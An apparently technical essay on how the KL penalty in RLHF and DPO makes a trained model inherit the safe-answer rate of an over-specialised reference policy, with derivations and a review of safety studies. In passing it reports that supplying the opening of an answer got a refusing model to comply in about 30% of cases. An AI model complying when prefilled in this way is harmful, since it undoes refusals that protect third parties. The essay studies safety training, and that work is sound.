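# How KL-regularised RLHF and DPO inherit the distribution of an over-specialised reference model

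## Reference policies, KL penalties and mid-training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Most implementations also subtract a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the action is a whole answer y to a prompt x, and its probability is written π(y|x).

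The KL penalty is meant to preserve what the frozen reference model already does well. But it depends only on probabilities, so it preserves the reference's bad behaviour as strongly as its good behaviour. If earlier training on narrow text has left the reference assigning very little probability to safe answers on some prompts, the penalty discourages the trained model from becoming safe on those prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular substitute for RLHF, relies on the same kind of reference and raises the same concern.

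### From pretraining to the reference

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, papers and books. Mid-training continues with the same objective on a smaller, more selective set of text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion. The mid-training data had a larger share of long documents, reasoning, coding, instruction following and records of AI agents at work.

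According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data with some general text mixed in. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as improving mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling of long texts without losing basic competence.

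*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), gives a full recipe that shows how specialised the data can get. Training used up to 500 billion tokens. Three quarters were code repositories, proposed code changes, build logs and agent traces, a fifth was text reused from the pretraining data (replay), and the remaining twentieth was long-context material. None of the seven data sources is a safety dataset. The recipe is for coding agents, so this is not a criticism, but it shows how a model can train on hundreds of billions of tokens in which people mostly ask for working code and get it.

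Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers train the model to predict good answers to example prompts, token by token, which turns a model that continues text into one that responds to questions. The amount of data varies widely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 SFT examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. The SFT recipe for the K2-Horizon flagship uses 330 billion tokens, more than many developers use for mid-training.

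Preference training begins only then. The developers make two copies of the SFT checkpoint (a saved set of the model's weights), one to train and one to freeze as π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference is the initial SFT model and that the policy starts from the same weights. Lambert says the instruction-tuned model is the most common reference and gives an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as an alternative.

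So the mid-trained model is normally not the reference. SFT comes between the two, and a skew from mid-training reaches the reference only if it persists through SFT. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of this sequence for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, a stage that extends the model to longer texts, SFT, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

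Some effects of mid-training survive SFT. Singhal and colleagues applied the same SFT to a model with and without mid-training. The mid-trained version solved 64.5% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 60.7% for the other. But this result concerns coding skill, which their SFT also taught, so it doesn't show whether a low probability of safe answers would also survive.

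Developers sometimes depart from the conventional order of the stages. For the K2-Horizon flagship, they start five separate reinforcement-learning runs from the final mid-training checkpoint, merge the five resulting models into one, and run SFT last. A KL penalty measured from the starting point of such a run would keep the policy close to the mid-trained model, with no SFT in between to soften the effects of mid-training.

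### KL divergence

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, with each answer weighted by its probability under the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

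Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example changes the result to 0.51 nats. Because the standard penalty averages over the policy's own answers, it is large when the policy puts substantial probability on an answer that the reference makes very unlikely, and small when the policy stops doing something the reference did. Lambert identifies this as the characteristic property of the direction used in RLHF, and it is the property that matters for an argument about rare safe answers.

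The training code estimates the KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy, computing each answer's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and averaging the differences. An exact calculation would require summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible.

### Preferences, rewards and the penalty

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and an answer that the judge rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The judge preferred the longer answer.

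To get from such choices to a score, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the reward gap between them:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these chances unchanged, so absolute reward levels can't be inferred from comparisons. Developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number, so that the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

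The RLHF objective puts the reward and the drift together. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from a training set and answers sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. (Notation varies: Liu and colleagues write τ for the same quantity.)

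One reason to penalise KL divergence from the reference model is to preserve the quality of the text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which established the penalty for RLHF on language models, asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. Another reason is to keep training stable, particularly when the reward model is noisy, as Liu and colleagues mention.

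The most discussed reason for the KL penalty is that reward models make errors. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. A policy pushed hard to score well will find bad answers outside that range that score highly. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and tidy mathematical reasoning with a wildly wrong result among the symptoms. Keeping the policy near the reference keeps it closer to answers that the reward model can score reliably. The penalty is a crude remedy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage a faulty reward can do without correcting the reward.

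*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) adds another purpose, preserving prior knowledge from the reference. This helps the model keep skills such as writing clear sentences, but it also preserves any habit of complying with requests that the model should decline.

Some current recipes omit the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10*, a course lecture on regularisation, Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from the training of reasoning models and agents, where a program can check the result and there is less of a learned reward to exploit. The GLM-5 developers removed it, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In the book, however, Lambert says that most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty as of 2026. Inheriting the reference model's distribution is therefore more of a concern for preference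 training than for post-training as a whole.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Developers need an algorithm to optimise this objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, uses a second network to estimate how much better or worse each answer did than expected, and raises or lowers the probabilities of its tokens accordingly, with a limit on the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the second network and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

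PPO's limit on each update is different from the KL penalty. The limit keeps the policy close to its most recent version, so many small updates can still move it far from where it started. The KL penalty applies to the policy's total divergence from a fixed reference model, so of the two, only the penalty can make the policy retain the skew of an over-specialised reference.

DPO optimises the same objective without a reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs, using a loss that compares its log-probabilities with those of the reference. The original procedure samples both answers in a pair from the reference and then collects preferences, but many developers use pairs that other models wrote. Where the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute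 reference on the preferred answers.

### One prompt and two references

Suppose a user asks a model for a script that copies the saved passwords from a colleague's browser. Every possible answer is either acceptable, meaning it declines or asks whether the colleague has agreed, or unacceptable, meaning it supplies the script. The safe-answer probability, p, is the total probability that the reference model assigns to acceptable answers.

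Suppose one reference model comes from general training and gives an acceptable answer with probability p = 0.5, while another has been heavily specialised on coding requests and has p = 0.001. The developers want to raise p to 0.99 for both.

If the policy shifts probability between the two groups but leaves the proportions within each group alone, the KL divergence is as small as it can be for that shift. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 then gives a divergence of 0.64 nats. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.99 gives 6.78 nats, more than ten times as much for the same final behaviour. At β = 0.05, a value that Lambert's lecture cites from an open training codebase, the penalties are about 0.03 and 0.34 units of reward.

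Whether a penalty of 0.34 is large depends on the scale of the reward. The 2019 paper rescaled its reward model so that scores on the reference's own answers had a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the reward can outweigh a penalty of 0.34 if declining scores clearly higher. With β at 1, the penalty would be 6.78 standard deviations, which is much harder to outweigh. Starting from the specialised reference plainly incurs a larger penalty, but that alone does not show that training must fail.

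### The argument

"Skew" here means the gap between how the reference spreads its probability over kinds of answer and how its developers would want it spread. The skew persists only if several conditions hold together. One of them, that the optimum reweights the reference, can be proved. The others depend on the particular model, its data and its training settings, and could vary from prompt to prompt.

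1. The optimum of the RLHF objective is a reweighted reference: each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward and on β.
2. Mid-training has skewed the reference, and SFT has not undone the skew, so that p is very low on prompts where safety matters.
3. The reward gap available between safe and unsafe answers is too small, at the β in use, to cancel the skew.
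4. Training does not escape by another route, such as stopping somewhere other than the optimum or carrying over safe behaviour learned on other prompts.

Therefore the trained policy keeps the skew.

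## When a reference policy counts as over-specialised

Premise 2 is that mid-training can leave the reference policy with a very low probability of safe answers, and that SFT doesn't undo this. Testing it requires a definition of "over-specialised" that someone could apply to an actual model.

Write p(x) for the safe-answer probability on a prompt x. Choose a threshold ε, say 0.01, and a set of prompts covering many topics and kinds of user. Then

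F(ε) = the share of prompts in the set for which p(x) < ε

A reference policy is over-specialised if F(ε) is large on a wide set of prompts because the model was trained on a narrow body of text. A model that mishandles only questions about lock-picking has a local fault, so it does not count. The definition also excludes a low p with another cause, which probably needs a different remedy.

There is no natural value for ε. If the trained policy is to be safe 99% of the time, each tenfold fall in p adds about 2.3 nats to its KL divergence from the reference, with no point at which the difficulty suddenly begins. (A small p also raises the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference.)

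Showing that specialist text caused a high F(ε) requires a control. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* uses a suitable one, a second copy of the model that continues training on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens, with every other training detail unchanged. If F(ε) is just as high in such a copy, the specialist text is not the cause.

### Low entropy, lost capability and deliberate misalignment

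Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different answers, regardless of what they say. Suppose a model has a thousand equally likely answers to a request for a colleague's passwords, and 999 of them are working scripts. Its entropy is high (6.9 nats), but its probability p of a safe answer is only 0.001. Another model gives one fixed refusal with probability 0.99 and one script otherwise. Its entropy is only 0.06 nats, yet it is almost always safe. Narrow training may well lower entropy, but low entropy and over-specialisation do not imply each other.

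Lost capability means the model can no longer write a sensible refusal or recognise a dangerous request. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* measures forgetting as prediction error on held-out web text, which is a reasonable check for general damage. But refusals make up a tiny part of web text, so that error could stay about the same while p drops sharply.

A cybersecurity model from Cisco illustrates the difference between capability and skew. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It refused or safely handled 54.25% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 93% with one. The weights were the same, so the model could decline many requests it answered by default. The system prompt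 is part of x, so any value of p should be reported with the system prompt used.

Over-specialisation is a side effect of text that the developers chose for other reasons, so deliberate misalignment does not count. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, describe DeepHat, a rival family of cybersecurity models, as intentionally uncensored and optimised for offensive work. A DeepHat model might have a very low p on requests for attack code, but its developers wanted that, so it has no skew in the sense used here.

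### Hard cases

A narrow model that refuses everything has p = 1 on every harmful request, so it would pass a test made only of harmful requests. On harmless requests its p is close to 0, because the acceptable answers are mostly helpful ones. The definition counts this model as over-specialised, skewed towards refusal. The prompt set therefore has to include harmless requests. *MedRiskEval* (2025) checks a family of medical models with XSTest, which has 450 prompts in total, some harmful and some harmless.

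A model can be varied and still often unsafe. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) gives refusal rates for three general-purpose base models on 200 harmful requests, before instruction training: 97.5% for Qwen, 47.5% for LLaMA and 29.5% for Ministral. Ministral's low rate isn't over-specialisation, since no narrow text produced it. The KL penalty would be just as large, but replacing specialist text with general text would not help.

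A model can also be safer in its own field than outside it. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, tested a telecoms model built on Gemma-2B. It gave harmful answers to 50% of dangerous telecoms requests and to 88.5% of those in HexPhi, a general set. If that gap came from the telecoms training, the model is over-specialised, because the definition requires testing on a wide set of prompts. A company whose users ask only about base stations could reasonably care more about the telecoms figure. The opposite pattern also occurs. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces 1,100 high-risk medical queries because general safety training does not necessarily carry over to medicine, so a wide test set needs specialist prompts too.

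The hardest case is a model whose sampled answers look normal after SFT. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world of drugs and outcomes and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about it. For one model, they removed every training passage that explained how to bring about a harmful outcome. After SFT, this model, like the others, refused direct harmful requests. But when the experimenters supplied the opening of the answer, it complied 30.6% of the time, having inferred how to cause harm from text that only described what the drugs do. Further fine-tuning on harmless data raised compliance to 43.2%.

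This model is not over-specialised on direct requests, where its p is high. Its p is considerably lower in contexts that supply the opening words, so a tester who samples only direct requests would miss the problem. The increase after further fine-tuning is a separate matter because it depends on how the weights respond to new training, which cannot be read from the reference's current probabilities.

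### Measuring the skew

The most direct way to estimate p is to sample n answers to each prompt and measure the share judged acceptable. This works poorly when p is small, which is the case of interest. With p = 0.001, a batch of 100 samples contains no acceptable answer about 90% of the time, and a tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. After 100 samples with no acceptable answer, the tester can conclude only that p is probably below 0.03. That bound is too loose to estimate the penalty for reaching 99% safety, which is nearly 6 nats larger from p = 0.0001 than from p = 0.03.

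Many safety tests take one answer per prompt. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt then yields either a refusal or a failure, and the result can be the same whether p is 0.6 or 0.99.

An average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals vary across prompts. Ministral's 29.5% could mean that p is 0.295 on every prompt, in which case raising p to 0.99 would take about 1.2 nats per prompt. It could also mean that the model always refuses 59 of the 200 requests and almost never refuses the other 141, which would be far worse for preference training.

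A person or program also has to judge the answers. Paramkusham counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", and at first the search missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. This inflated one model's apparent rate of harmful answers several-fold and looked like a collapse in safety.

Log-probabilities avoid the problem of rare events. The tester writes a safe answer and adds up the log-probabilities that the reference gives to its tokens, which yields the exact log-probability of that answer, however unlikely it is. But p is a sum over every acceptable wording, so one written answer gives only a lower bound on p, usually a very loose one. For example, a 40-token refusal whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability below one in a million, even under a model that nearly always declines in some wording.

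Scoring the same answers under the specialised model and its general-text control is more informative, although a lower score under the specialised model may only mean that it now words its refusals differently. Entropy is the weakest of the three measures because it does not show which answers are acceptable, but it can still indicate that a model has become repetitive. A sensible protocol would use sampling where p is moderate and log-probabilities where no sampled answer is acceptable, and would report the distribution of p over prompts rather than its mean.

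### Evidence that a late skew persists

The best controlled evidence for premise 2 comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). It defines a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that the model draws on when it plays a given character, such as an AI assistant. The alignment prior is close to what "skew" describes here, before SFT.

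The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then mid-trained them on 50 billion. For some models, they added synthetic documents (articles, lectures, stories) about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice and taking either the aligned or the misaligned option. The documents made up about 1% of the data when they were included throughout training. In other versions, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of them only during mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

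The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. Every model went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. Both datasets included safety examples.

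The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The figures after SFT and DPO were measured with a system prompt telling the model it is an AI assistant.

| Synthetic documents added | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout training | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI, mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
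| Misaligned AI, final billion tokens | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Aligned AI, throughout training | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned AI, mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned AI, final billion tokens | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Inserting documents later had a larger effect on the base models, and part of that effect remained after SFT and DPO. When misaligned documents were added in mid-training, the gap over the model with no added documents fell from 22.5 points to 5.8. When they were added at the very end, it fell from 28.8 points to 6.5. With other system prompts, or none, up to 11 points remained. The benefit of aligned documents lasted better, at more than 20 points in every version.

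The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout training ended up less misaligned than the model with no added documents. So a skew in the base model does not reliably predict a skew in the same direction after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

These rates describe models that had been through both SFT and DPO, so they don't separate what each stage removed. The reference policy in this pipeline is the model after SFT and before DPO. The skew was also mild compared with the earlier password example, since even the worst base model chose the aligned action 26.5% of the time. That figure measures how often the model gave the letter of the aligned option when shown two written options, not how often it would have written the aligned answer unprompted.

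Ordinary specialist text rarely describes how an AI system should behave, whereas these documents were almost entirely about that. Even so, their effect was weaker on unfamiliar scenarios. On the textbook questions, misaligned documents in mid-training produced a gap of 20.2 points in the base model, which fell to 2.5 points after SFT and DPO with the same system prompt. The experiment shows that a small amount of text added in mid-training can still have an effect after post-training, but not that medical notes or source code would make a model less safe.

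### Models trained on specialist text

Most studies of specialist training start from a model that already has safety training, and their results vary widely. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports a 47.8-point fall in safety after Llama-2-7B-Chat was adapted to several fields in turn. Paramkusham adapted small models to health, law and finance, and the rate of harmful answers from the safety-trained ones rose by only 3.3 points on average. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than its general counterparts and that three others were less safe. Because such studies usually train on the narrow text after the safety training, they can't show whether safety training would have overcome the narrow text's effects.

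A direct test would be to specialise a base model, give it and a general-text control the same SFT, and compare their safety, but such tests are scarce. The closest is one branch of an experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). In that branch, a small model that finished pretraining on mathematics refused harmful requests about as often after SFT as one that finished on web text.

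Other studies also specialise a base model first, but they don't compare it with a general model trained on the same instructions. Djuhera and colleagues tested two telecoms models whose instruction data had no explicit safety examples. Both gave harmful answers to roughly three quarters of the requests in DirectHarm, another general set. Djuhera and colleagues mainly blame the missing safety examples, but without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the telecoms text contributed.

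Cisco continued pretraining a Llama base model on 8 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, then applied SFT and DPO. Yang and colleagues report that the resulting chat model passed 95% of the HarmBench prompts, compared with 62.75% for Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models had different post-training, and Cisco's ran with its default system prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specialist text. The 95% result does show that a model built on a specialised base can answer safely at a high rate, at least with a suitable system prompt.

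## What the RLHF optimum keeps from the reference policy

Premise 1, that the optimum is a reweighted reference policy, can be proved mathematically in a few lines. The proof also shows that how much of a skew survives depends on whether the reward distinguishes between the answers in question.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is then

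J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The reward r(y) equals β · ln(exp(r(y)/β)), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · ln[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, turns it into one:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

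With this substitution the objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The policy has no influence on Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the one and only maximiser. With the prompt restored, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Maximising reward minus penalty therefore amounts to matching a fixed target distribution, π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradient of the objective is proportional to the gradient of −KL(π‖π*).

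The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the maximum. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) state both as working hypotheses in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. A real network shares its weights across all prompts and trains for a limited number of steps. So π* is the policy that training aims for, but a trained model may stop short of it or reach a different policy.

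### The odds rule

Dividing the optimum's probability for one answer by its probability for another cancels Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

Now suppose that all acceptable answers to a prompt have the same reward, that all unacceptable answers have the same lower reward, and that the gap between them is Δ. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives a rule for the safe-answer probability. If it is p under the reference and q under the optimum, then

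q / (1 − q) = [ p / (1 − p) ] · exp(Δ/β)

The new odds of a safe answer equal the reference odds times exp(reward gap/β).

Real rewards vary within each group. The rule still holds if exp(Δ/β) is replaced by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's safe answers, divided by the same average over its unsafe ones. High rewards dominate an average of exponentials, so a few overrated unsafe answers can shift the odds a lot. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model mistakenly scores one in every thousand password-copying scripts one unit above the rest. This changes the odds as much as scoring every script 0.31 higher would.

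*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' theorem, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. The odds rule is then the standard Bayesian one, in which posterior odds equal prior odds times the strength of the evidence. If the reference has p = 0.001, the prior odds are 999 to 1 against a safe answer, and raising the safe rate to 99% takes evidence of about 99,000 to 1 in favour. Halving β squares the strength of the evidence.

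The analogy is limited because a reward is not an observation and developers choose β for practical reasons, so the posterior is not a calibrated belief. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in an earlier RLHF experiment, and it offers little guidance on settings such as β. It is mainly useful for distinguishing a bad target from a failure to reach the target. Any skew that π* inherits from the reference policy is part of the target, so a better optimiser won't remove it.

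The result also holds for agents. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, with the reward assigned to the sequence.

### How much reward a rare safe answer needs

In the password example, p is 0.5 under the general reference and 0.001 under the specialised one. Rearranging the odds rule gives the reward gap needed to bring each to a 99% safe rate. The table adds three other starting points. Its last column shows the safe rate at the optimum if the gap is only 0.46, which is just enough for the general reference to reach 99%.

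| p under the reference | Gap needed for 99% | Gap at β = 0.1 | KL divergence at 99% | Safe rate with a gap of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.60β | 0.46 | 0.64 nats | 99% |
| 0.1 | 6.79β | 0.68 | 2.22 nats | 92% |
| 0.01 | 9.19β | 0.92 | 4.50 nats | 50% |
| 0.001 | 11.50β | 1.15 | 6.78 nats | 9% |
| 0.000001 | 18.41β | 1.84 | 13.62 nats | 0.01% |

The same reward that makes the general model safe 99% of the time leaves the specialised one safe only 9% of the time, as the argument predicts. The specialised reference is 500 times less likely to answer safely, but it needs a reward gap between safe and unsafe answers only 2.5 times as large to reach 99%. The required gap grows with the logarithm of how rare safe answers are, so making them another thousand times rarer adds just 0.69 to it.

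The Bradley–Terry model converts these reward gaps into the rate at which human judges prefer the safe answer. If the developers use the fitted reward without rescaling it, a gap of 1.15 corresponds to a rate of 76%, and even the gap for one safe answer in a million corresponds to only 86%. Judges comparing a refusal with a password-stealing script would probably prefer the refusal more often than that, provided that their instructions tell them to consider safety.

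The required reward gap depends on β. At β = 1, the specialised reference needs a gap of 11.5, which corresponds to judges choosing the unsafe answer about once in 100,000 comparisons. Ordinary preference data could hardly establish such a low rate, so a reward model trained on it would probably not learn so wide a gap.

GX-Chen and colleagues show the effect of β in a small simulation with two good answers. The more likely one has a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one, about 6.7 times less likely under the reference, has a reward of 1. The odds rule predicts that the optimum will start to favour the rarer answer as β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. For the password request, with p = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, safe answers become the majority once β is below 0.145 and reach 99% at 0.087.

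The KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference once the reward gap is large compared with β. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a version of this for groups of similar reasoning paths, which they call strategies. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on that strategy, even when the reference spreads its probability over many. They regard this as a fault, since a model with only one way of solving problems is fragile. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, accuracy collapsed late in training even with a KL penalty. The same property helps a developer who is trying to overcome an unsafe reference.

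RLHF raises the safe rate only if the reward model scores a refusal above a working script. If it scores them equally, the safe rate stays at 0.1% for every β. If it scores the script higher, the optimum is less safe than the reference, and weakening the KL penalty lowers the safe rate further. A reward model trained mostly on coding comparisons, where the working answer usually wins, could plausibly score the two equally or favour the script.

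### Proportions among equally rewarded answers

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor in the odds rule is 1, and β drops out:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)

Suppose nine in ten of the specialised reference's rare safe answers to the password request are curt refusals, and the rest decline but also suggest asking the colleague or explain how a person can export their own passwords. If the reward model scores both kinds 1.15 above the scripts, the total safe rate rises from 0.1% to 99%. Curt refusals go from 0.09% to 89.1% and helpful ones from 0.01% to 9.9%. The ratio between them stays at nine to one, whatever the value of β.

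A decomposition of the KL divergence shows why. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove that when answers fall into two groups that don't overlap, the divergence splits exactly into separate parts. In the notation used here,

KL(π‖π_ref) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q · KL_safe + (1 − q) · KL_unsafe

The first two terms depend only on how much probability each group has. KL_safe measures how far the policy has changed the proportions within the safe group, and KL_unsafe does the same for the unsafe group. When safe answers have equal rewards, changing their proportions increases the penalty but does not increase the reward, so KL_safe is zero at the optimum.

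The optimum keeps the nine-to-one ratio of curt to helpful refusals because the reward doesn't favour changing it, even though the KL penalty for doing so is small. At a 99% safe rate, reversing the ratio would add 1.74 nats of KL divergence, or a penalty of 0.17 reward units at β = 0.1. If the reward model scored helpful refusals 0.22 higher than curt ones, the two kinds would be equally common, and a gap of 0.44 would reverse the ratio. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.22 corresponds to judges preferring the helpful refusal 55% of the time.

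GX-Chen and colleagues focus on equal rewards because they are standard in training on tasks with checkable answers, where every correct answer scores 1. To test the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either number if the format was right. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, and most of those produced 1, which the base model already favoured.

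The experiment agrees with the theory about the direction of the bias but goes beyond it in size. At the optimum, the mix of 1s and 2s would be the same as in the base model. Unless that mix was already extreme, a run that produces only one number has overshot the optimum, presumably because training on limited samples reinforces whichever answer happens to come up more. So the reference's proportions are not a guaranteed floor for rare answers in practice. (GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a correction, which raises the reward of good answers that the reference makes rare.)

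"Equal reward" means equal according to the reward model. This matters for safety because two refusals may get the same score even though one names a tool that extracts passwords. If the reference produces mostly that kind of refusal, the optimum does too. Responses that differ only in ways the reward model does not score keep their relative proportions from the reference, however safe the trained model looks on the distinctions that the reward model does score.

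An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely, does change the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding one with coefficient η to the objective raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η). When η equals β, a nine-to-one ratio between two individual answers becomes three to one. But the bonus flattens the whole distribution, so it raises the relative probability of both rare nonsense and rare good answers.

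### Bias with a perfect reward model

Xiao and colleagues argued in 2024 that the optimum would inherit the reference policy's skew even with a perfect reward model. For two answers to a prompt, they write each answer's probability at the optimum as the share that the reference gives it times the share that the reward gives it, rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The result differs from what the reward alone would produce unless the reference gives both answers equal probability.

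The conclusion follows, but "bias" has a particular meaning in their paper. Their ideal model gives each answer in proportion to exp(r), so that its answers reproduce the preferences of the people who judged them. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the model should suggest coffee 70% of the time. With a reference that suggests coffee with probability 0.001, the optimum suggests it only 0.2% of the time at β = 1, but 83% of the time at β = 0.1, which is above the 70% target. The direction of the error therefore depends on β as well as on the reference.

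Matching preferences is a sensible standard for matters of taste, and Xiao and colleagues restrict it to prompts without a single correct answer. It's the wrong standard for the password request. If 76% of judges prefer the refusal, a developer doesn't want a model that hands over the script 24% of the time, yet a model that refuses 99% of the time is biased by this standard. Their result therefore proves that the reference influences the optimum, which the closed form already shows, but it doesn't prove that a perfect reward leaves the model unsafe.

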